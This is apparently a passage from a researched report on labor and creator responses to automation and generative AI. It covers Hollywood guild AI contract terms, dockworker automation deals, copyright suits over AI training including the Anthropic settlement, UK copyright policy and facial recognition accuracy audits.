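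These rules cover only AI text that nobody has published or exploited before. A studio might therefore try to get around them by publishing an AI-written story first and then assigning it as source material. The companies promised not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision", though the guild would presumably have to prove that intent.

A company may not require writers to use ChatGPT or any other program that generates script text, but it may require programs that write nothing, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent, which it can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. If it agrees, the finished script counts as the writer's own work. A writer who doesn't want to work from an AI draft supplied by the company can only turn down the job.

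The two sides did not settle whether AI may be trained on guild members' scripts. Both reserved their legal rights, so the guild can still argue that such training is unlawful. Other copyright owners have taken that question to court.

By the concession test, the guild objected mostly to the deployment terms. It had demanded that AI not write scripts, and it settled for a rule requiring studios to pay and credit its members as if AI had not written the scripts. But Article 72 doesn't stop a studio from filming an AI script that no writer has worked on. Such a script might be hard to copyright, because American law requires a human author, and this requirement may protect writers as much as the contract does.

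### Actors: replicas and synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA's 118-day strike dealt with two technologies that look alike on screen. A digital replica copies the voice or likeness of a real performer. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that passes for a human actor but is not recognizable as any particular one.

According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. The studios disputed that description at the time. Fortune (2023) reported that Fran Drescher, then the union's president, called informed consent and compensation for replicas a "deal breaker".

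Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 deal, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning them, or notice at hiring if that is later, according to the union's *FAQs on AI*. The actor must sign the consent separately, and it must include a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer will use the replica. The employer owns the replica, much as it owns the footage, but needs fresh consent for a different use or for use in another project.

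The contract bases pay for a replica on the work it replaces. A producer who uses an actor's replica in a scene must pay the actor for the days the scene would have taken in person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). If a background actor's replica plays a principal character, the producer owes the background actor pay for the days that part would have required, plus residuals, the payments performers receive when a film or show is reused. As with the writers, the studio may use the technology but saves little on wages.

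Without the actor's consent, producers could digitally change a performance that stayed "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded" or use a replica to dub it into another language. They could also refuse to hire anyone who would not agree to a scan. Asked whether this was allowed, the union told members that "the short answer is yes", adding that producers had already been doing it less openly.

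The protection against synthetic performers was weaker. A producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration", which could include payment. The union defended this clause by arguing that companies could otherwise have used synthetic performers without asking anybody.

### What the renewals of 2026 changed

Writers and actors agreed to their next contracts without going on strike. Writers ratified theirs on April 24, 2026, and actors ratified theirs in June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three.

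The writers' AI terms barely changed. The memorandum signed by the WGA (2026) amends only the paragraph of Article 72 that obliges companies to meet the guild twice a year, if it asks, about their use of AI. A company must now also notify the guild in writing if it is paid to license scripts to an unaffiliated firm for training a public, commercially available AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any", but it cannot veto the license or claim a share of the money. The clause does not cover training by the studio itself or by an affiliate. A guild web page, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers". This sounds firmer than the contract, which lists remuneration only as a subject for the meeting.

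Writers had other priorities in 2026. The WGA (2026) calls the health fund a key focus in its summary of the deal and projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to the fund.

Actors won more on AI. The main source for the changes below is the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), and some of the older rules come from SAG-AFTRA's answers to members.

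| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not expressly covered | Same protections as scanned replicas |
| Changes that stay within what was "scripted" | No new consent, and no rule on which script counts | Only a script the actor had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Replicas the producer did not create | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the day-performer rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
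| Dubbing into another language | No consent | Consent, for productions that start filming from July 1, 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed as far as the actor had already consented | Barred where use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Sale of a replica | A new owner needed consent for new uses | The seller also stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the terms |
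| Reason for scanning | None required | An "articulable business reason", which producers need not volunteer |
| Licensing performances to train AI | No express clause | Written notice and a meeting on request, as for writers |

Other new clauses forbid sexualized replicas of children, restrict producers' use of fingerprints and iris scans, and require producers to keep replicas secure. Most of the changes close loopholes in the 2023 deal. The dubbing clause goes further by reversing a rule the union had defended three years earlier as standard practice.

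The union had been expected to seek a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production using a synthetic performer would have paid a union compensation fund what a human would have earned, so it would have saved no wages. Two studio sources said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the AMPTP would not consider the tax, because studios were not yet using synthetic performers and do not like to write rules for technology that has no record of use.

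The studios agreed instead to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica may matter more. A producer might argue that a stunt is too dangerous for any human, but a replica could perform it too, and a real actor has consent rights and receives a fee when a replica is used.

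The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty deters producers. A producer would have to give notice, bargain and possibly go to arbitration, which Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month, and an arbitrator could award more than a human actor's fee. That should discourage a producer who only wants to save one actor's wages. The deterrent would be much weaker if arbitrators accepted a lower budget as additional value, which the published terms do not rule out.

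### The actors who wanted a ban

Some actors objected to the technology itself, so a fee would not satisfy them. Anne-Marie Johnson, a member of SAG-AFTRA's national board, voted against the 2023 contract and explained why in RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Board Members Explain ‘No’ Votes* (2023): "Only human beings should be used in what we create for public consumption." Satu Runa, an actor and director, said in Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Contract Falls Short on AI* that the union should have opposed synthetic performers outright because working with the technology would normalize it.

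Other opponents sound like prohibitionists but accept some uses of AI. The actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman said that generative AI had no place in entertainment and that human actors must play humans. But in Axios' *Justine Bateman says generative AI has no place in entertainment* (2023), she called for consent and compensation for digital doubles and accepted replacing an actor when a stunt double's life would be in danger. In effect, she wanted to ban synthetic humans and allow replicas on strict terms.

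Shaan Sharma, who sat on the board and the negotiating committee, also voted no, but he mainly objected to how consent worked. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he told the Los Angeles Times. "It's coercion." He told WEMU (2023), a public radio station, that a producer could get an actor to agree "for a buck" and that few actors have the clout to refuse. A minimum price and a rule against turning away actors who decline a scan might have met his objections on replicas. The 2026 contract sets a minimum price for replicas the producer did not create, but a producer with an articulable reason can still insist on a scan.

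The union gave its members several reasons for not seeking a ban. Federal law limits what a union can force employers to bargain over, mainly to wages, hours and working conditions, and it is unclear how much of AI those cover. A ban also would not bind companies that have no contract with the union. Crabtree-Ireland told a Brookings panel that even a longer strike would not have stopped AI, the Los Angeles Times reported.

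SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2023 contract with 78 percent of the vote and the 2026 contract with 91.4 percent, on a turnout of 19.3 percent according to Screen Daily (2026). Neither vote measures support for a ban on AI, because actors could vote no over pay or vote yes while opposing AI itself, and most did not vote in 2026. Welk notes in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that a contingent still wants an outright ban.

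### The West Coast docks: selling the work rules

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had faced a similar choice more than sixty years earlier. In the 1950s, gangs of longshoremen still loaded most cargo by hand, as sacks, crates and barrels. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won control over how the work was done after a strike in 1934. Its rules capped the weight of each sling load, set minimum gang sizes, and sometimes required longshoremen to unload a pallet delivered by truck and stack the goods again. Employers saw much of this as paying for unnecessary work.

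In 1957 a union committee asked delegates whether to continue "guerrilla resistance" to new methods or to sell the employers some flexibility. Harry Bridges, the union's left-wing president, favored selling. In October 1960 the union and the Pacific Maritime Association signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers gained the right to bring in machines, change methods and drop men they did not need, as long as the work stayed safe and nobody had to work unreasonably fast.

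In return, the employers paid $29 million into a fund over five and a half years and promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman. If machines reduced the available work, the fund would top up those men's pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or retire at 62 and receive the same sum in payments of $220 a month.

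Members ratified the agreement by roughly two to one. Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco longshoreman known for his books on mass movements, objected that one generation had no right to sell working conditions that an earlier one had won. A larger payment would not have met his objection.

The fund never had to pay the wage guarantee, because Pacific trade grew quickly enough to keep registered men busy. Employers at first gained more from dropping the old rules than from buying machines, and the men were lifting heavier loads by hand. Within a few years Bridges was pressing the companies to mechanize faster, a clear sign that the union had objected to the terms of mechanization rather than to the machines.

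The harm fell mostly on other people. Men in the lower "B" category had no such guarantee, and those who might have joined the trade later found fewer openings. Containers then moved much of the packing inland, where members of other unions, or no union, could do it. The dispute over that work, along with employers' use of permanent crews who bypassed the union hiring hall, led to a strike of more than 130 days in 1971 and 1972. The union still kept the basic bargain, and in 2008 it recognized employers' right to automate terminals in exchange for jurisdiction over maintaining and repairing the new equipment.

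### The East Coast docks: keeping the machine out

In the 1960s, New York members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, accepted smaller work gangs in return for a guaranteed annual income. The union also won royalties on containers that its members still receive. By 2024 its position had hardened. That June it broke off talks over a gate system at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without union labor. On October 1 about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike. Besides a large raise, the union demanded "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation".

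The best argument for this demand comes from what happened after other ports automated. A union that accepts payment for one generation of machines has fewer members when it bargains over the next. Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, pointed to terminals where cranes worked with very few people and argued that foreign-owned shipping lines were taking American wages out of port towns. The United States Maritime Alliance, which represents the employers, replied that crowded ports needed to stack containers more densely, which automated cranes do well, and that handling more cargo would create more work.

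The strike ended after three days, when employers offered a 61.5 percent raise over six years. The two sides left automation for further talks. President-elect Trump backed the union in December, writing that the savings from automation were far smaller than the harm it did to longshoremen. The two sides reached a full agreement in January 2025, and members ratified it the next month with almost 99 percent in favor.

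The contract, which runs to September 30, 2030, keeps the previous contract's ban on building fully automated terminals or using fully automated equipment, defined as equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers may use semi-automated equipment if the two sides first agree on staffing and workforce protections. The main example is the rail-mounted gantry crane, already in use at Norfolk, Virginia. It stacks containers by itself, but an operator in an office takes over to load a truck. According to press reports, the deal requires employers to add one union job for each additional crane of this kind.

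The union therefore did not get the ban on semi-automation it had struck for. The order of events helps with the concession test, because a raise ended the strike without ending the union's objection to automation, and job guarantees then made semi-automation acceptable. This evidence is imperfect, since the 61.5 percent raise depended on settling the whole contract by January, which gave members a financial reason to agree. But the union has not named any payment for which it would allow a fully automated terminal with nobody working in it.

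### The Teamsters and the human safety driver

In 2023 the Teamsters backed a California bill, AB 316, that would have required a trained human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed it by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state regulators already had the power to keep such vehicles safe. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The union has sought the same rule in other states.

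The safety argument is reasonable. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, software fails in ways that are hard to foresee, and a person on board can deal with a burst tire or a police officer. Some companies have put people back in the cab. Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Within weeks it returned an observer to the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the software still did the driving.

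Aurora's experience shows that automated driving can continue with a human on board. But requiring one removes most of the commercial reason for it, because the company still pays a wage for every trip and gains little from the truck's ability to run while a driver sleeps. The Teamsters' demand leaves the technology legal and prohibits one use of it, moving freight with nobody on board. Companies whose only product is a driverless truck would understandably call that a ban.

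The California bill was also stricter than the prohibition in the ILA dockworkers' contract. It required a person in each vehicle, whereas the contract allows one operator in an office to supervise several cranes.

On paper, AB 316 was a conditional moratorium, because it called for a state report after at least five years of testing and would have let legislators reconsider the rule after that. Good enough crash data would answer an objection based only on safety, but the report was to cover jobs as well, so even a truck that never crashed could have failed. The Teamsters might accept guarantees like those the ILWU won in 1960, but it is unclear who would provide them. Most American truck drivers do not belong to a union, and the companies developing the software do not employ the drivers it would replace.

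### When a union will take terms

One explanation for these differences is that unions accept a machine when it leaves work for their members. SAG-AFTRA's contract supports this, because it treats two very similar technologies differently. The union set a price for replicas, which need an actor who consents and gets paid. For synthetic performers, which need no actor, it asked for a tax designed to remove the savings, then settled for a test that producers may struggle to pass. Runa and Bateman made the same distinction. On the docks, the ILA accepted cranes with an operator but refused equipment without one. The Teamsters want a human on board for much the same reason.

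The 1960 agreement fits less well. Containers eventually eliminated most of the work of packing a ship's hold, and the ILWU had sold the work rules that might have slowed their adoption. The agreement protected the income of men already registered, who were also the people voting on it. A secure livelihood for current members therefore seems to explain more than the survival of the work does. Yorkshire's mill owners seem never to have offered the croppers anything similar.

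Such an offer requires employers who can afford it and a contract that binds their competitors. The Pacific Maritime Association had both, since trade was growing and the agreement covered every major employer on the coast. The AMPTP's members are in a similar position, at least until much of the audience moves to films from companies that never signed. The Teamsters have no comparable agreement across the trucking industry, so they turned to legislators, as the croppers did. SAG-AFTRA has also lobbied for AI laws, even though its chief negotiator told a union summit that collective bargaining was "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2026).

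The explanation does not cover Johnson, who objected to what audiences would watch, or Hoffer, who thought the old rules should not be sold. Their unions outvoted them without answering their objections. The other questions will return soon, since the writers', actors' and East Coast dockworkers' contracts all expire between May and September 2030. By then the studios may regularly use synthetic performers, and if so, they could no longer refuse to put a price on them on the grounds that they are hypothetical.

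## Artists and authors against unlicensed training

The Writers Guild's contracts left open whether a studio may train AI on its members' scripts. Most novelists, illustrators and musicians work for themselves and have no such contract, so they have relied on copyright instead. Since the start of 2023, they and the publishers, record companies and studios that own much of their work have brought dozens of lawsuits against AI companies. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight new ones that month.

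Lawsuits are an imperfect guide to what artists object to. A court can award money for copying or order it to stop, so plaintiffs have to describe their injury as copying, even if they mainly object to losing work to a machine.

### What training does with a picture or a book

To build an image generator, a developer downloads captioned pictures from the web, often billions of them. To train a diffusion model, the type behind Stable Diffusion, software adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network (a program containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers) uses the caption and the noisy picture to estimate the noise. The software compares this estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and a caption and remove the noise step by step to produce a new picture. Language models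 train on text by predicting the next word or part of a word.

Developers copy works when they download them for training. It is less clear what remains of the works in the finished model. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes models as translating works into "statistical representations of the world", and for most pictures no recoverable copy seems to survive. In 2023, however, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion for 350,000 of its most heavily duplicated training images and recovered about a hundred near-copies.

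### Taking the work and replacing the artist

Artists make two complaints about generative AI. One is that developers took their work without asking, naming or paying them. Campaigners ask for "consent, credit and compensation", and in January 2026 almost 800 creators signed a declaration that included the line "Stealing our work is not innovation" (Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026). The other complaint is that machine-made art should not replace human art, wherever the developer got its data. Bandcamp, an online store for independent musicians, acted on something like this view when it banned AI music outright the same month.

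A license resolves the complaint that developers use artists' work without permission, but it doesn't stop them from replacing the artists. Suppose a developer asks an illustrator for permission to train on 200 magazine covers, pays a fee the illustrator thinks fair and publishes the names of everyone who contributed. A year later, the magazine generates its covers and stops commissioning the illustrator. The license may even have made this easier, because the magazine no longer has to worry about a lawsuit. Adobe says it trained its Firefly generator on licensed stock pictures and public-domain work, but Firefly can still produce a cover that someone would otherwise have drawn.

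A second illustrator, who refused to license anything, loses the same commissions and gets no licensing fee. The right to refuse protects an artist's pictures but not the artist's job, because a model can learn what magazine covers look like from other artists' work.

Money could still satisfy some people who fear replacement, much as it satisfied the West Coast longshoremen. But it would have to reach artists whose work was never in the training data, and a copyright license pays only the owners of the works it covers. No fee would satisfy an artist who thinks pictures ought to come from people.

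### The visual artists' case

The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, in the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. They later added Runway as a defendant. Their original complaint called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool", which overstated how much of each picture a model keeps. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023 but let the artists revise them. In August 2024 he found the main copyright claims plausible enough to proceed to evidence, without deciding whether they were true.

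The court still has not ruled on whether the training was lawful. In September 2026, Orrick postponed the next major hearing to September 29, 2027, according to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases. At that hearing, he will consider whether the artists can represent a wider class and whether either side should win without a trial. He has not set a trial date. The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law.

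Credit has made the least progress of the three demands. American law sometimes forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work, and artists have sued AI developers under this rule. Orrick dismissed these claims in the Andersen case. In August 2026 another federal judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit against Meta on similar grounds, though the artist may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Even a win would not put an artist's name on a generated picture, because developers can rarely tell which of several billion training images shaped it.

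### What Anthropic paid the authors for

Authors have won $1.5 billion from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a settlement over pirated books, not over training. In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company for downloading books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had collected more than seven million pirated books, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in American law that permits some copying without permission. He did not extend that protection to Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies, and a trial over that library was set for December.

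The two sides settled that August for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and owners have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The payment is about $3,000 per book before costs, or about 2 percent of the $150,000 per work that the law allows for deliberate infringement. The authors could have received nothing if they had lost at trial or on appeal.

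Authors received nothing for most of the seven million files. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. These rules probably excluded many foreign and self-published authors, who have less reason to register. UC Press' *Anthropic Settlement* explains that the settlement also excludes books that Anthropic bought, took apart and scanned. Alsup had approved that practice. Authors whose books were scanned this way were never asked and received nothing beyond any royalty on the copy, so they have the same complaint about training as authors whose books were pirated.

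The payment may not be for books that trained Claude. Anthropic stated that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The company must destroy the downloaded files. In return, owners gave up their claims over the listed books for conduct up to August 25, 2025. They kept any claims about later conduct and about what Claude writes, which Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) stresses in its advice to AI companies. The settlement gave Anthropic no license to train and, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* points out, did not set up a system for paying authors in the future.

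The first checks went out in the week of November 23, 2026. They paid $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 works, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). That is about 70 percent of the total, and the rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit, due by September 2027. For most trade books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, so a novelist with one eligible title would have received about $1,100. The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million and were awarded more than $101 million.

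The high claim rate shows that authors and publishers will take money for past copying. It is weak evidence that they would agree to future training, because the settlement did not require them to. Some authors and publishers opted out to bring their own suits. Alsup's ruling on training does not bind other courts, and because of the settlement, no appeals court will review it in this case. Music publishers are separately suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs and other works.

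### Record companies make deals

Record companies went further than the authors and sold licenses. In June 2024, the three largest, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, whose AI products turn typed descriptions into finished songs, for training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and then Suno that November.

All three settlements came with licenses. Udio agreed to build a subscription service that would use licensed music and keep users' creations on its own platform. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement with Suno. These agreements ended much of the argument over taking music without permission, but the song generators stayed in business and the record companies now earn money from them.

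The AI firms benefited too, because they got rid of some of their most dangerous opponents and gained legal access to famous catalogs. Investors had valued Suno at about $2.45 billion just days before its deal with Warner.

It is much harder to say what musicians gained. The companies kept the financial terms private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money reaches performers. Universal said its artists could choose whether to take part. Warner promised artists and songwriters control over whether their names, voices and compositions appeared in new AI music, but the promise did not clearly cover training on recordings, which record companies often own. Irving Azoff, a veteran manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, welcomed the opportunity but warned that artists tend to get very little when companies announce partnerships. Screenwriters have a similar problem, since their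 2026 contract entitles their union to notice of some training licenses but not to a share of the money.

Musicians with no hit to license have even less to gain. A composer of background music for advertisements competes with Suno whether or not Suno has paid Warner, and the licenses removed the legal threat that might have shut Suno down.

Film studios are also on both sides. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan requiring Midjourney to copy the images and videos it used for five generations of models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. No individual illustrator could easily afford a lawsuit on this scale, so artists may benefit if the studios win.

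Midjourney has demanded that the studios suing it disclose their own use of AI, Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back*. A judge ordered the studios to produce some of that information but refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. A studio can object to someone copying its characters and also want its own generator without contradicting itself. A concept artist it employs might support the lawsuit but dread what the studio does with the technology afterward.

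### Britain's abandoned exception

British artists have opposed a proposed change to copyright law. Developers who train commercial AI in the United Kingdom generally need permission to copy protected works. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that would let them use works without permission unless the owners had opted out. It asked the public to compare this with three alternatives: leaving the law as it is, requiring licenses in all cases, and a broad exception with no opt-out.

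Paul McCartney and Elton John joined the campaign against the proposal. The government received 11,520 responses. Of those who responded through its online portal, 88 percent wanted licensing in all cases and 3 percent supported the opt-out plan, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. Many respondents used template letters, so these figures reflect how well the creative industries organized as much as what the public thought. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked the plan because they thought it was stricter than the rules in competing countries.

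In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta helped fund, Biga (2026) argues for an opt-out system. He says that licensing every work would be slow and expensive, and that countries that restrict training may end up without models that understand their own language and culture. With an opt-out, he argues, creators could still withhold their work, and copyright would still apply to anything a model produced. He concedes that an opt-out works only with clear, machine-readable notices. But an illustrator cannot attach a notice to every copy of a drawing that other people have posted. Copyright on outputs also helps only when a generated picture resembles a particular work closely enough, so it does not help an artist whose clients stop hiring them.

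The dispute delayed a data bill, which the two Houses of Parliament sent back and forth (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, 2026). To get the bill passed, ministers agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out exception and would not change copyright law until it was confident of the results.

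Artists had stopped the exception but had not won the rules they wanted. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on. It collected more than 10,000 signatures, and Phelan wrote in it that it "isn't about rejecting technology". The government replied in August that it was still reviewing the matter. In October the chair of the Commons culture committee had to ask, in a letter titled *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was now in charge of it.

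Existing law may also do little about models that companies train abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England but dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then lost its remaining copyright claim in the High Court in 2025. Getty took that ruling to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the appeal will not settle every UK question about AI and copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

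The campaign resembled a blocking coalition, an alliance that agrees on what to stop but not on what should replace it. Its members agreed on licensing in principle but differed over who should benefit. Many wanted the government to stay out of the licensing market, and some asked for fairer terms between large companies and individual creators. The government has chosen not to intervene for now, which leaves the terms to be negotiated in private contracts.

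The alliance still acts together to block proposals. When Australia considered a similar opt-out in October 2026, all 23 members of a British federation of creators' groups signed a letter opposing it, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

### Whether training is like learning

Defenders of unlicensed training compare it to the way people learn. Painters look at thousands of other people's pictures, and nobody thinks they owe a fee for what they learn. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work but not its facts, ideas or general style, so a model that learns only those takes nothing that belongs to the artist. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt rely partly on this distinction in a suit over about 104,000 photographs of cars. They argue that training was fair use and that their outputs copy only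 a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup accepted the comparison between training a model and teaching a person. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works.

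Artists reply that a student doesn't download a permanent copy of every picture in the museum, and that no student can then produce a million pictures a day for a company that sells them. Judge Vince Chhabria made a similar point two days after Alsup's ruling, in a case authors brought against Meta. He called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that such works had damaged their sales.

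The comparison between training a model and teaching an apprentice is strongest on style, which artists have always borrowed from one another. It is weaker on scale, because customs that made sense for human apprentices may not suit a machine that can serve every client at once. It also addresses only the complaint that models take artists' work. An illustrator could agree that a model learns exactly as an apprentice does and still not want a magazine to use it for illustrations.

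### Artists who refuse

Interviews can show more about that second complaint than lawsuits can. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. They recruited on Reddit and Twitter and invited people with positive or negative views of AI. The artists wrote fan fiction, drew, crocheted, made ceramics and designed video games. Those who gave their ages were between 20 and 33. Eight never used generative AI and six rarely did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

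Many artists and authors objected to training without consent, and some thought permission would help. One fan artist compared unlicensed training to "tracing", or copying someone's drawing without permission, which is taboo in fan communities. This artist thought a model trained on work that people had agreed to share would be more ethical, like using a template that its creator had offered to everyone. But the same artist also believed that judging art only as a product leads to "a less empathetic more miserable world", an objection that a license would not address.

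Others doubted that consent would be enough. One woman thought that asking permission would make AI "a lot more ethical", but worried that the resulting model might still produce images demeaning to other people. Another participant had stopped posting art online and didn't trust developers to honor an opt-out, which also could not cover a forgotten blog from 2013. A man who crocheted presents for his friends valued making and giving them, which a developer could not license.

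Taylor and colleagues interpret refusing AI as a way to preserve communities in which people make art for one another. This is the best case for refusing even licensed AI, because generated pictures could fill such a community without connecting its members. Refusal also burdened some artists, who recorded themselves drawing so that nobody could accuse them of using AI.

Some participants in the study did not want to keep AI out of art. Two put much of the blame on an economy in which artists must sell their work to live, and one of them preferred to campaign for workers' rights and rules on AI's use. A science-fiction writer used AI to edit her pitch letters, though she would never use it for her stories.

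Fifteen volunteers cannot show how common any of these views is, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim they can. Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, so the group may not represent illustrators who depend on that income. But their refusal is hard to dismiss as a bargaining position, because most of them had little income from art to protect and several gave their work away.

Four participants saw some artistic promise in AI when its pictures looked surreal or broken. The fan artist who feared a more miserable world had enjoyed early image generators because "you could see a machine struggling to comprehend stuff", but was disappointed that newer ones were "intruding in artist territory". Better AI made this artist less accepting of the technology, whereas it made people in Friis and Riley's survey of occupations more willing to accept automation.

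## Campaigns to ban facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how closely that list resembles others. Phones and passport gates use it to check that someone is who they claim to be. Police mostly use it to search a database for anyone who looks like the person in a picture. Early criticism focused on the software's errors, which its makers could fix. But many AI-ethics critics later demanded that governments stop using it altogether, and some argued that a more accurate system would do more harm.

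### What Gender Shades measured

The best-known evidence of error comes from software that guesses whether a face is male or female, rather than whose face it is. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test collections contained few dark-skinned people, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the study counted the three darkest types as "darker". The table shows the percentage of faces each product misclassified.

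| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The products' overall accuracy, between 88 and 94 percent, did not show these gaps. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so photo quality might have explained the gaps. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied most. There Microsoft's product made no mistakes about men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

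The study tested whether software misjudged politicians' sex, which is a different error from picking out the wrong suspect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested face matching in 2019. Many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although some of the most accurate showed little difference.

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) found that all three companies tested in *Gender Shades* responded within seven months by releasing new versions, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. A critic who objected only to unequal error rates could reasonably have expected public testing to solve the problem.

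### Why a fix could make things worse

Suppose police photograph everyone at a protest march. Software that works badly on dark skin will fail to identify some Black marchers and misidentify others, leading officers to the wrong addresses. More accurate software would prevent those mistakes, but it would also give police the name of everyone who marched. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared checking the algorithm for bias to "trying to solve police brutality by checking the gun isn't racist". Keyes objects more to police having this power than to the software's errors.

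Critics also worry that fixing the software's errors makes it easier to sell to governments. Virginia's experience partly supports this concern. The state banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then replaced the ban a year later with a rule allowing products that score at least 98 percent on one NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), studies showing better accuracy had eased lawmakers' reservations. Rising crime and better-prepared lobbyists also contributed to the reversal, so it is hard to say how much the studies mattered.

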